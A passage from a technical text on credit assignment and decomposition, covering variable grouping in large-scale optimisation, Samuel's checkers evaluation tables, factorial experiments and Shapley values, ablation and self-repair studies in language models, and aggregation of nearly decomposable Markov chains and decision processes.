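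Omidvar and colleagues compared their method, differential grouping, with an older one called CCVIL, which reports an interaction only if changing one variable improves the score at one value of a second variable and worsens it at another. Such a reversal makes it impossible to choose the first variable on its own, so CCVIL tests for something close to what a designer needs to know. But a reversal may occur in only a small part of the space, and CCVIL has to find one by sampling and may stop before it does. It usually took about 1.8 million evaluations, and it classified entire Rosenbrock functions as separable. When an interaction is present throughout the space, differential grouping can detect it without a lucky sample, but it also reports harmless interactions, such as those between parts that multiply each other's positive scores.

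A correct grouping improves the result when one optimises the groups in turn. On a benchmark with 20 Rosenbrock groups, the faulty grouping led to an average final score of about 11 billion, where lower is better. The same optimiser reached about 1,170 when given the true groups.

But a correct grouping does not guarantee a good result. Differential grouping split one function perfectly, yet it finished with a score of 341 million, while a competing method with a cruder grouping reached 189 million (lower is better). Later experiments with the correct groups and a different optimiser brought the same function almost to zero, so the first optimiser had been poor at improving the pieces.

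### Testing whole blocks at once

Those later experiments come from Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge (2018), *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization*, which mainly aimed to reduce the number of tests needed to find the groups. The method tests one variable against all the remaining variables at once. If there is no interaction, that single test replaces up to 999 tests of individual pairs. If there is one, the method splits the remaining variables in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting until it finds the individual variables responsible.

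It then tests the whole group found so far against everything outside it, and repeats this until a test adds nothing new. In the chain above, testing x₂ adds x₃, and testing the pair then adds x₄.

For *n* variables this takes fewer than 6*n* log₂ *n* evaluations, or about 60,000 for 1,000 variables. A fully separable function of that size takes about 3,000, compared with a million for the original method. The average across two sets of benchmarks was 14,700. *An Efficient Recursive Differential Grouping* describes how to save more evaluations by reusing the results of earlier tests.

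The recursive method correctly grouped the interacting variables in every Rosenbrock benchmark in the first set. Its errors came mainly from the threshold, which Sun and colleagues set for each function in proportion to the smallest score among ten random points. The thresholds ranged from about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to more than five million. On one fully separable function, the threshold was too low, and the method put all 1,000 variables into a single group. On two others it was too high, and the method missed real interactions. A threshold chosen for one system can therefore be useless for another, even when the test is the same.

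Testing blocks can also miss interactions that pairwise tests would find, because the effect of a block is the sum of its pairwise interactions, and these can cancel. Take f = x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, with the same range for all three variables. Increasing x₂ raises the effect of x₁, and increasing x₃ by the same amount lowers it equally. If the method moves x₂ and x₃ together, the effect of x₁ doesn't change, and the method classifies all three variables as separable. Repeating the block test with steps of different random sizes makes an exact cancellation unlikely.

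*Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search* (2026) applies a version of differential grouping to a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score from earlier evaluations, so the test requires no additional runs of the real system. The paper summarises the result as the fraction of pairs of variables that end up in different groups, which is 1 if every variable stands alone and 0 if all of them are in one group. Ten variables in two groups of five would give 0.56. The paper warns that a high value can reflect missed interactions instead of an additive structure. This risk is greatest where there are few earlier evaluations from which the surrogate could capture interactions.

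When people already know part of the structure, they don't need to search for it. *Exploiting Separability in Multi-Scale Grey-Box Bayesian Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which one group of variables enters through known equations and only the rest takes substantial resources to evaluate. Solving the known part exactly reduced the gap to the best possible score by a factor of between 11 and 100 million, compared with modelling everything together. All 13 benchmark problems had the required structure, so the results show how much a true split can help but not how often one exists.

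### Groups that share a part

Placing every linked variable in one group is safe, but in a long chain it puts the whole system into a single group and leaves nothing to split. The alternative is to let groups overlap. The chain above already has this form:

f = g₁(x₁) + g₂₃(x₂, x₃) + g₃₄(x₃, x₄).

Fishburn studied utilities of this type, known as generalised additive utilities. Statisticians predict data with a similar form, the generalised additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. It adds together a smooth curve for each variable, and later versions include terms for selected pairs of variables, which may overlap. The sum can also represent a transformed expected score, such as its logarithm. The model then averages before taking the logarithm, as a designer who cares about average scores should.

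Splitting the score into groups still makes it easier to choose good parts when the groups overlap. If each variable in the chain has ten possible values, the designer can find the best x₂ and the best x₄ independently for each value of x₃, then choose the x₃ with the best total. This takes 200 evaluations of small terms instead of 1,000 evaluations of all three variables together. A chain of ten such variables takes 900 small evaluations instead of ten billion evaluations of full combinations. The 2*e* guarantee also still holds, because its proof requires only that the designer maximise the approximate score, however many parts each term contains.

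Overlap causes more trouble for credit assignment. x₃ appears in two terms, and adding x₃² to the first and subtracting it from the second leaves the total unchanged. The terms alone therefore do not determine how to divide the score between x₃'s link with x₂ and its link with x₄. A critic should judge x₃ by the sum of both terms.

Sun, Li, Ernst and Omidvar (2019) changed the recursive method so that it breaks a chain at the variables that two components share. This splits functions that the earlier version would have left in one piece, but the resulting components still depend on one another. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) uses overlapping terms in branch-and-bound, which divides the space of solutions into regions and discards those that cannot contain the best one. Discarding a region requires a limit on how good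 its solutions could be. Such limits are hard to obtain without a formula for the score, so the method exploits the way some functions split into terms with shared variables.

### Samuel's two evaluation functions

Samuel's checkers programs could not search every line of play to the end of the game, so they used an evaluation function as a local standard for moves. His work includes an early change in that function from an additive form to grouped features.

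The first version was a linear polynomial, a weighted sum of board features. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel gave the program a "redundant and incomplete" list of features and left it to learn their signs and weights. After eight or ten hours of play, it could beat the person who had written it. So an additive approximation can support a lot of learning, even in a game where the value of one feature depends on others. An advanced piece may be strong with support behind it and weak without it, but a weighted sum adds the same amount for it in both cases.

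Samuel later replaced the sum with signature tables. A signature table has an entry for every combination of values of a few features, so it can record any interaction among them. A file in the SAILDART archive (1973) describes 27 features divided among nine tables of three. The program first rounds each feature to one of three, five or seven values. Each of the nine tables then produces one of five values, three second-level tables combine these outputs, and a final table combines the results into a single score for the position.

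If each first-level table takes one feature of each kind, it has 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 entries. The nine tables together have 945, and the three second-level tables have 125 each. One table for all 27 features would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The hierarchy makes the problem manageable by restricting how features in different tables interact: they can affect each other's value only through the five-level summaries. Features in the same table can still interact in any way.

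This imposes a different condition from additivity. Two combinations of features that produce the same summary must be interchangeable in every position. If they are not, the higher tables cannot correct the mistake, because they receive the same summary for both. The designer's choice of which features to group therefore matters as much as the contents of the tables.

The tables also need more experience than a polynomial does. A polynomial with 27 features has 27 weights, and any position can provide evidence about all of them. The tables have well over a thousand entries in total, and each position provides evidence about only one entry per table.

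In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel thought the tables, together with an improved procedure for learning from book moves, were "much superior" to the polynomial. Because he also changed the learning procedure, this comparison does not isolate the benefit of representing interactions. The program's play also improved because new ways of pruning the search let it look much further ahead. Even with these changes, it could not outplay checkers masters.

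## Testing the parts by controlled experiment

A controlled experiment changes one part at a time, whereas Samuel had changed two things at once. It has four steps:

1. Run the system as it stands and record the global score.
2. Change one part, run the system again, and record the difference. This is the part's single effect.
3. Restore that part and repeat step 2 with each of the others.
4. Change the parts two at a time, and compare each joint effect with the sum of the two single effects.

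Any difference in step 4 is the interaction that the four-score test measures. For ten parts, the single changes take 11 runs (one baseline and one run per part), and the pairs add another 45. If scores are noisy, each run has to be repeated many times and its scores averaged.

### What has to stay the same

A single effect is meaningful only if nothing else that matters differs between the two runs. The easiest thing to control is the input. Suppose the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 5. If the old and new versions get different inputs, the difference between two runs has a variance of 25 + 25 = 50. If they get the same inputs and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 5, so a tenth as many runs give the same precision. A learning system also needs resetting between runs, because otherwise the later version benefits from what the earlier one learned.

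Holding the other parts fixed is ambiguous when parts respond to one another. Suppose two pumps supply a building, and each speeds up when the pressure drops. If we switch off one pump and let the other respond, the pressure may hardly change. If we instead lock the other pump at its old speed, the pressure halves. Both experiments are properly controlled, but the first tests whether the building can do without the pump we switched off, and the second measures how much water that pump was supplying.

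The experimenter must also decide what replaces the output of a "removed" part in a running program. The replacement could be zero, an average value or the output from another run, and the choice can change the result. Any disturbance may do some damage, so it helps to make a change of similar size to parts that should not matter and check that the effect on the score is different.

### Two faults and a spare

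Even a perfectly controlled experiment can miss a part's contribution if a fault or a substitute elsewhere in the system masks it.

Suppose a system scores 1 if parts A and B both work and 0 otherwise. If both are faulty, repairing only one leaves the score at 0. A critic that tests one repair at a time will discard both repairs, although together they would fix the system.

Suppose instead that A and B can replace each other. If both work, removing either one alone changes nothing. A critic that tests one removal at a time will conclude that the system needs neither part, even though deleting both would break it.

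| | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither, only A, only B, both | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Gain from repairing one part when both are broken | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing one part when both work | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

In each case, single changes reveal the effect from one starting point but not from the other. Testing both single repairs on a broken system and single removals on a working one is therefore safer, and takes 22 runs for ten parts, but it can still miss parts that matter. Suppose a system succeeds if A and B both work or if C and D both work. Adding any one part to an empty system doesn't help, and removing any one part from the full system does no harm, so only changes to pairs show that the parts matter.

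### Averaging over orders

The last row of the table gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To calculate it, take every order in which the parts could join the system, record how much the score rises when a given part joins, and average these rises. For part *i* of *n*, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

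where the sum runs over every set S of parts that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of parts in the set.

The part added last is credited with the whole point when both parts are needed, and the part added first is credited with it when either is enough. Each part is added first in one of the two orders and last in the other, so each averages ½ in both cases. The values always add up to the total gain from installing all the parts, which is 1 here, whereas in both cases the single effects sum to 0 from one starting point and to 2 from the other.

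A Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. It is ½ in both cases here, although one system needs two repairs and the other needs only one. The sign of the interaction distinguishes them, so a critic should report it alongside the values. The problem is even clearer in the system that runs out of memory when all ten of its parts are new. In any order, the first nine upgrades add a point each and the tenth takes away nine, so every part has a Shapley value of zero, even though any nine of the upgrades together are worth 9 points.

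Computing the exact values requires scoring every combination of parts, which takes over a billion runs for 30 parts. We can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders in which to add the parts. A hundred orders take at most 2,902 runs, since they all share the empty system and the full one. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and adding a part never lowers it, the standard error of each value is at most about 0.05.

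### Designs between 11 runs and 1,024

Ten parts with two versions each have 1,024 combinations. A full factorial experiment runs all of them and reveals every interaction among any number of parts. The one-at-a-time method takes 11 runs but doesn't reveal any interactions. Fractional factorial designs run a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

Suppose we have three parts, A, B and C, and can do four runs. We run the system with only A new, with only B new, with only C new, and with all three new. Each part is new in two runs and old in the other two, so we can estimate its effect by subtracting the average result of the runs where it is old from the average result of the runs where it is new. Each estimate uses all four runs.

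Using only four runs depends on the assumption that interactions between the parts are negligible. Suppose C has no effect, and the system scores 10 when A and B are both new and 0 otherwise. The four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The average is 5 when C is new and 0 when C is old, so C appears to add 5 points. The design can't distinguish C's own effect from the interaction between A and B, because the two produce the same pattern in these four runs. Statisticians call such effects aliases.

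Larger fractions separate more of these effects. For ten parts, a standard design with 16 runs separates the single effects from one another but mixes them with interactions between pairs of parts. With 32 runs, the single effects are also separate from the pair interactions, but some of those interactions are still mixed with each other. Separating all the single effects and pair interactions takes 128 runs, and still requires assuming that interactions among three or more parts are negligible. This assumption is often reasonable when parts make small adjustments to a score. It fails badly when a system succeeds only if all ten parts work, because a fraction of the runs is then informative only if it includes the one successful combination.

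The smaller designs also handle noise well. In the 16-run design, each effect is a difference between two averages of eight runs. To get the same precision by changing one part at a time, we would have to do each of the 11 runs eight times, or 88 runs in total. The one-at-a-time method is therefore most useful when runs are precise and the question is about one particular state of the system.

### LEX and the changing search tree

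Dietterich and Buchanan's example of a critic that experiments was LEX, a program that learned to solve integrals symbolically. *Learning by Experimentation* (Mitchell, Utgoff and Banerji, 1983) describes the program. LEX started with a set of legal operators, such as integration by parts or moving a constant outside the integral, and had to learn heuristics, which are conditions under which each operator is worth applying.

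LEX's performance element searches a tree of expressions. It applies an operator to the integral, then further operators to the result, until it reaches an expression with no integral left. The search tree is the trace. The critic uses the shortest solution found so far as its standard and marks each step along that path as a good use of its operator.

A step that leaves the path may still lead to an equally good solution, so the critic can call the problem solver again to search from the state the step produced. It marks the step as a mistake only if the resulting solution is more than 1.15 times as long as the shortest known one, or if the search finds no solution.

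LEX can solve the integral of 3*x* cos *x* in three steps by integrating by parts with *u* = 3*x*, moving the constant outside the remaining integral of 3 sin *x*, and integrating the sine. If it instead begins by moving the 3 outside, it leaves this path but still finishes in three steps, so the critic should not penalise that choice. If it begins by integrating by parts with *u* = cos *x*, the remaining integral contains *x*² sin *x*. The quickest way to continue is to integrate by parts again, which returns LEX to the original problem and brings the total to five steps. The critic marks this choice as a mistake because its tolerance allows only 3.45 steps when the shortest solution takes three. If the shortest solution took 20 steps, the critic would allow alternatives of up to 23.

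This resembles a one-at-a-time experiment, in which the critic changes one decision and compares the scores, except that the other decisions cannot stay the same. After one choice of *u*, the program has to decide what to do with 3 sin *x*, and after the other, with an expression in *x*² sin *x*. A new operator at the top of the tree replaces everything below it, so there are no corresponding later decisions to hold fixed.

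LEX therefore compares the best solution it can find after each choice. Because the search doesn't always find the shortest continuation, the result depends on how well the program handles the new expressions as well as on the choice itself. A good step may lead to an integral that LEX has not yet learned to solve, and the critic will then mark the step as bad even though the weakness is in what follows. As in the earlier case of two faults, correcting the first decision has no visible benefit until the program also learns the second. The tolerance protects alternatives that are nearly as short as the known path, but only if the search finds them.

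### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this method on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, the type of chip in the Atari games console, and disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. They checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

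Disabling any one of close to 1,600 transistors made no difference to any game, while disabling any one of about as many others stopped all three. The remaining few hundred each affected only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game may happen to need while starting, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

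This experiment was about as well controlled as an experiment can be, since a simulation can restart every run from the same state and change exactly one transistor. Its weaknesses were the unit it tested and the score it used. A single transistor is too small to have a purpose that can be described in terms of games, much as an instruction in Friedberg's programs had little merit apart from its group. And a score with only two values per game cannot distinguish a transistor that does nothing from one whose function another transistor can perform. Testing pairs would reveal some of these substitutes, but there are more than six million pairs.

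### Backups in language models

Researchers can experiment on a language model almost as freely as on a simulated chip. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers and adds its output to it. The layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In an ablation experiment, researchers replace the output of a head or layer, run the model on the same text, and measure what changes.

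By 2024, several groups had reported that later components partly make up for ablated ones, an effect they called self-repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), the most systematic of these early studies found that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single explanation.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a component's effect self-repair can hide in GPT-2 small, an old and well-studied model. The test uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The score is the margin by which the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Three attention heads help write the correct name, but ablating all three changes the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with these eight backups does 1.9 times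 as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on the intact model cannot always find a backup. If a backup is completely dormant, its activity and its single effect may be identical to those of a head with no role in the task. To tell them apart, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much the size of the effect grows. This is the four-score test with the three main heads treated as one part. It captures interactions of every order between that group and the candidate head. Testing the model's 141 other heads this way takes 284 evaluations, whereas testing every pair of the 144 heads would involve 10,296 pairs.

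The method ranks a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached about 67%, and guessing would give 50%. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead identified the backups no better than guessing, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disturbed. The method requires someone to supply the main heads first.

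Both kinds of masking occur in these networks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify links between components as AND, OR or ADDER gates, according to whether the receiving component needs all its inputs, needs any one of them, or adds them up. Most methods for mapping a network start from a normal run and corrupt one link at a time. This finds AND gates but can miss OR gates, because another input is enough. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring one link at a time finds OR gates but can miss AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore do both. They assign links that matter only when corrupted to AND gates, links that matter only when restored to OR gates, and links that matter both ways to ADDER gates.

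They checked the classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two links into the same component. For AND gates, removing two links did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The links into OR gates mostly performed the same function, as expected if they back each other up. But the classification depends on how many links each search keeps, and if one search keeps far more than the other, some ADDER links end up in the wrong class.

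Not every function has a backup of this kind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the components that represent whether something is alive. After removing the links it had identified, it searched the rest of four models again and found almost nothing that could do the same job. The search could still have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. Redundancy therefore has to be tested for in each case.

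### Separating damage from repair

The ambiguity about the pumps, over whether the rest of the system may respond, has a large effect on measurements of language models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same task of choosing between two names and split the result of an ablation into separate terms:

loss at the output = contribution removed − repair by the rest of the network.

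The repair has two main sources. Some heads normally lower the score of the name that the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name is weaker. Other components add more to the correct name's score. The final step that rescales the numbers before the output makes a smaller contribution.

Gupta and colleagues compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. In each, they ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 units of direct support for the correct name. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 units, so the margin ended up slightly higher than before the ablation. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the margin fell by about 0.38 units.

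In another experiment, they froze the main heads that would otherwise have responded to the ablation. Removing about 0.80 units of support from the smallest model raised its margin by 0.07 when the other heads could respond and lowered it by 0.73 when the main responders were frozen. Removing about 0.85 units from the largest model lowered its margin by 0.58 when the other heads could respond and by 1.02 when the main responders were frozen. A critic that used only the smallest model's output would rate the ablated heads as contributing nothing.

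When Gupta and colleagues compressed the relevant heads by storing their weights at low precision, 55% of the lost support showed up at the output of the smallest model and 91% at that of the largest, with some variation in between. A compression method meant to make models cheaper to run may therefore seem harmless on a small model but damage a larger one. The evidence comes from one narrow task. The experiments also left the heads that hold back the predicted name intact, and compression that damaged those heads too might change the amount of repair.

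### What an ablation removes

Ahmad and colleagues object to the value that earlier ablation studies substituted for a component's output. They had four models judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. Suppose a neuron has the value 9 for the true statement in a pair and 7 for the false one, so that the neutral value is the midpoint, 8. Setting the neuron to zero moves it from the midpoint toward the false value and beyond, eight times as far as the false value is, rather than removing its information about truth. For another pair with values of 9 and 1, zero is only 1.25 times as far from the midpoint as the false value is. The same ablation therefore has a different strength for each pair, and the experimenter hasn't chosen any of these strengths.

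Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the value in controlled steps between its two natural extremes. They tracked 81 downstream directions, small units such as single neurons, chosen because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. The contributions of 68 changed reliably and roughly linearly with the value. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they supported the correct answer more as the original signal weakened.

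On this account, self-repair comes from opposing connections that are already active in the intact model. An ablation removes the signal they were opposing and does not trigger a new response. This may explain many cases of apparent repair, but the straight line holds only between the natural extremes, and the experiments cover one type of question at one position in the text. The explanation also does not make the components any more independent, because each of these slopes is an interaction.

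Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern without removing anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. This effect develops during training. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also changes what the next layer does, even if the next layer's weights stay the same. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, where researchers have documented self-repair in detail, so corrections between neighbouring layers cannot account for all self-repair.

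## Parts that influence one another over time

One layer of a language model affects the next within a fraction of a second, but in other systems one part can take hours or months to affect another. An experiment that ends too early will not detect the interaction. An influence too small to measure in one step can also build up over many steps, so a designer who splits a system into parts needs to know how long they will stay nearly independent.

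### Rooms in a building

Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied nearly decomposable systems, whose variables form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Earlier work had covered only groups with no links between them.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within a room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

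Simon drew two general propositions from this: each group behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them in the long run only through their overall state. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict how the building's temperature will change.

The right local standard for a critic therefore depends on the period over which it judges. Over a few hours, it can judge the heater in each room by that room's temperature. Over a few days, it must also count the heater's effect on the other rooms, but it can still ignore where in the room the heater stands.

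Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought they were common in nature and society. Atoms bind more tightly within a molecule than between molecules, and people in the same department usually deal with one another more than with outsiders. He noted an exception in economics, where consumers have strong links to almost every industry. A shared component in a program, such as the table of symptom weights in the diagnostic example, can likewise keep the program's parts from being nearly independent. Simon also suggested that we may notice nearly decomposable systems partly because the others are too hard for us to understand. Their apparent frequency is therefore weak evidence that a new system will be nearly decomposable.

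### A chain with two blocks

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The following chain has two blocks, A and B, with two states each. Each row gives the probabilities of the next state.

| From | To A1 | To A2 | To B1 | To B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| A2 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
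| B2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.495 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, 0.98, 0 and 0. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which one step multiplies a particular pattern of probabilities. The two zeros correspond to imbalances within a block. If A1 is more likely than A2, the difference vanishes in one step, because both states lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The 0.98 corresponds to the imbalance between blocks. If block A is more likely than block B by *d*, the difference after one step is 0.99*d* − 0.01*d* = 0.98*d*, so it takes about 34 steps to halve. The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the even distribution over all four states, which never changes.

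If the chain starts in A, the probability that it is in B after *t* steps is ½(1 − 0.98ᵗ). A model that ignores the links between blocks predicts that the chain will stay in A forever.

| Steps | Chance of at least one crossing | Chance of being in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

The same links change how much credit a starting position deserves. Suppose the system earns a point for each step it spends in A, counting the starting step. Over 10 steps, starting in A is worth 9.1 points more than starting in B, close to the 10 points calculated by ignoring the links. Over 100 steps, the advantage is 43 points, but ignoring the links gives 100. The advantage never exceeds 50 points, however long the run.

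Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, set out the theory for Markov chains and used it to analyse time-shared computers. Following Ando and Simon, he described four stages. Each block of states first moves towards its own equilibrium, then stays close to it. Over a longer period, the blocks exchange probability while each remains near its internal equilibrium, and finally the whole system settles.

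During the third stage, a chain with one state per block can replace the full chain. To find the probability that the system moves from one block to another, we average the crossing probabilities of the first block's states, weighting each by the share of time the system would spend in that state if the block ran alone. In the example, this gives 0.01. If the system instead spent 90% of its time in a state with a crossing probability of 0.001 and 10% in a state with 0.02, the average would be 0.0029, and more than two thirds of the crossings would come from the rarer state. A test that sampled only typical states would underestimate the link between the blocks.

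A designer can check that the links between blocks are weak by adding up, for each state, the probabilities of staying in its block, and confirming that every sum is close to 1. The blocks must also settle quickly. Suppose we change the example so that each state stays where it is with probability 0.98, moves to the other state in its block with probability 0.01, and crosses with probability 0.01. The imbalance between blocks still takes 34 steps to halve, but an imbalance within a block now takes 23. By the time a block has settled, much of its probability has moved out of it, so the designer can never treat the block as both settled and separate.

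Courtois also describes an extension by Ando and Franklin Fisher to systems in which one group strongly drives another but receives only weak feedback from it. A pipeline of programs often has this form. One can analyse such groups in order, starting with the driver, and ignore the feedback in the short run.

### Bounds on the error

The theorems of Ando and Simon guarantee any desired accuracy if the links between parts are weak enough. They do not give a numerical threshold, which a designer needs to judge whether measured links are weak enough.

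A simple bound comes from running the full model and the separated model side by side with the same random moves. The two agree until the first crossing. If the probability of leaving a block is at most ε per step, the error in the probability of any event over *t* steps is therefore at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ εt.

In the example, the middle column of the table of crossings gives the bound, and the last column gives the actual error in the probability of being in B. They are close at 10 steps but far apart at 100 because the bound ignores crossings back. A designer who wants an error below 5% can look only five steps ahead when ε = 0.01, but about 500 steps ahead when ε = 0.0001.

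Over longer periods it is better to keep the links between blocks and merge the states within each block, a technique known as aggregation. Courtois's 1975 error analysis showed that the long-run probabilities calculated this way are off by an amount roughly proportional to ε, provided the blocks settle quickly. Several recent papers bound the error of aggregated models. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) shows that the error for a nearly decomposable chain can equal a general bound, so near-decomposability alone is not enough to justify a tighter one.

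Another approach allows a state to belong to more than one group. In *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains* (2025), a merged state can stand for portions of many original states. After *j* rounds of construction, the smaller model is either exact at all times or has no error for the first *j* − 1 steps. The method is suited to studying what happens soon after a change.

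How the error is measured also matters. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (2025) uses a distance that depends on both how much probability is misplaced and how far it has to move, so confusing two neighbouring queue lengths counts for less than confusing an empty queue with a full one.

A merged model can also match the original system on every quantity the designer chose to preserve but still give the wrong value for the one that matters. The method in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) preserves the average time the system waits in each block and the probabilities of where it goes next. In the paper's example, the original system eventually reaches its goal with probability 7/8, but the merged one does so with probability 5/6. The paper bounds this error without calculating the goal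 probability for the full system, using a small system of equations with one entry per block.

### Why a simple system can have a complicated value function

In a Markov decision process, the next state also depends on an action, and each step earns a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

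The value function V satisfies the Bellman equation, which for a policy π is

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [R(s′ | s, π(s)) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, P gives their probabilities and R the reward.

The value function is a useful local standard for a critic because it turns delayed results into an immediate judgement on each action. But a system with 30 on-off variables has over a billion states to evaluate. In a factored decision process, the next value of each variable depends on only a few others. If each depends on two, its behaviour under a given action can be described with four probabilities, and the whole system with 120. The designer can write down these dependencies or let a program learn them from data.

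In the late 1990s, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr pointed out that the value function can be more complex than the process that produces it. A chain of three variables shows why. A machine runs at the next step only if both it and its pump are running now. The pump runs at the next step only if both it and its power supply are running now. The power supply never changes, and the system earns a point for each step in which the machine runs.

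Let *x*, *y* and *z* be 1 if the power supply, the pump and the machine are running, and 0 otherwise. The reward is *z* now, *yz* after one step, and *xyz* at every step after that. With γ = 0.9, the value is

V = z + 0.9yz + 8.1xyz.

Each variable depends directly on at most two variables, and the reward depends on only one, but the largest term in the value involves all three. The power supply is worth 8.1 points if the pump and the machine are both running, and nothing if either has stopped. A critic that compared only the current score and the score one step later would detect no effect from the power supply.

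Koller and Parr responded by approximating the value function with a weighted sum of terms that each involve a few variables. In the example, even with every possible term for one or two variables, the approximation must be wrong by at least 8.1/8, or about 1 point, in some state. The reasoning is the same as for two parts, except that eight errors now have to account for the interaction.

Another way to simplify a decision process is to merge states with similar values. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) bounds the error this causes in value by *d*/(1 − γ), where *d* is the largest difference in value between states in the same group. The bound can be much larger than the actual error. If the four-state chain earns a point only in A1, the values of A1 and A2 differ by 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 10 points, but merging the two states produces an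 error of half a point. The bound also requires the groups and the states that represent them to match properly. In the paper's counterexample, they don't match, and the error is positive even though *d* is zero.

### Errors that fade

Sometimes a program cannot observe the state directly and has to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Even if the variables start out independent, they soon become correlated. In 1998, Xavier Boyen and Koller studied a method that ignores most of these correlations. After every step, it replaces the exact belief with a product of separate beliefs about small groups of variables.

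This adds a new error at each step, and one might expect the errors to pile up without limit. Boyen and Koller proved that they need not, because randomness in the process makes different beliefs more alike. Let *m* be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states. Each step then multiplies the old error by at most 1 − *m*. If the approximation adds at most *e* per step, the total is at most

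e + (1 − m)e + (1 − m)²e + … = e/m.

In the four-state chain, the rows for A1 and B1 overlap by 0.005 in each of four columns, so *m* is 0.02 and the total error is at most 50 times the error from one step. If the blocks had no links, *m* would be 0 and a wrong belief about which block the system was in might persist forever. The rare crossings between blocks make it risky to ignore the links, but they also let old errors fade.

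The result applies to the expected error, measured by relative entropy, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. It assumes that the program knows the true transition probabilities, that the approximation adds little error at each step, and that *m* is positive. The machine, pump and power supply fail the last condition because a system that has stopped never overlaps with one that keeps running. In a large system, *m* may also be tiny. Boyen and Koller gave a more useful bound for systems whose groups each mix quickly and depend on few other groups. Their guarantee limits the error in beliefs, but even a small error can change which action looks best.

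### Processes that share a budget

In weakly coupled decision processes, the parts compete for a limited resource but do not affect one another's states. In 1998, Nicolas Meuleau and colleagues handled large problems of this kind by calculating in advance how well each part could perform with different amounts of the resource, then dividing the resource among the parts as work went on.

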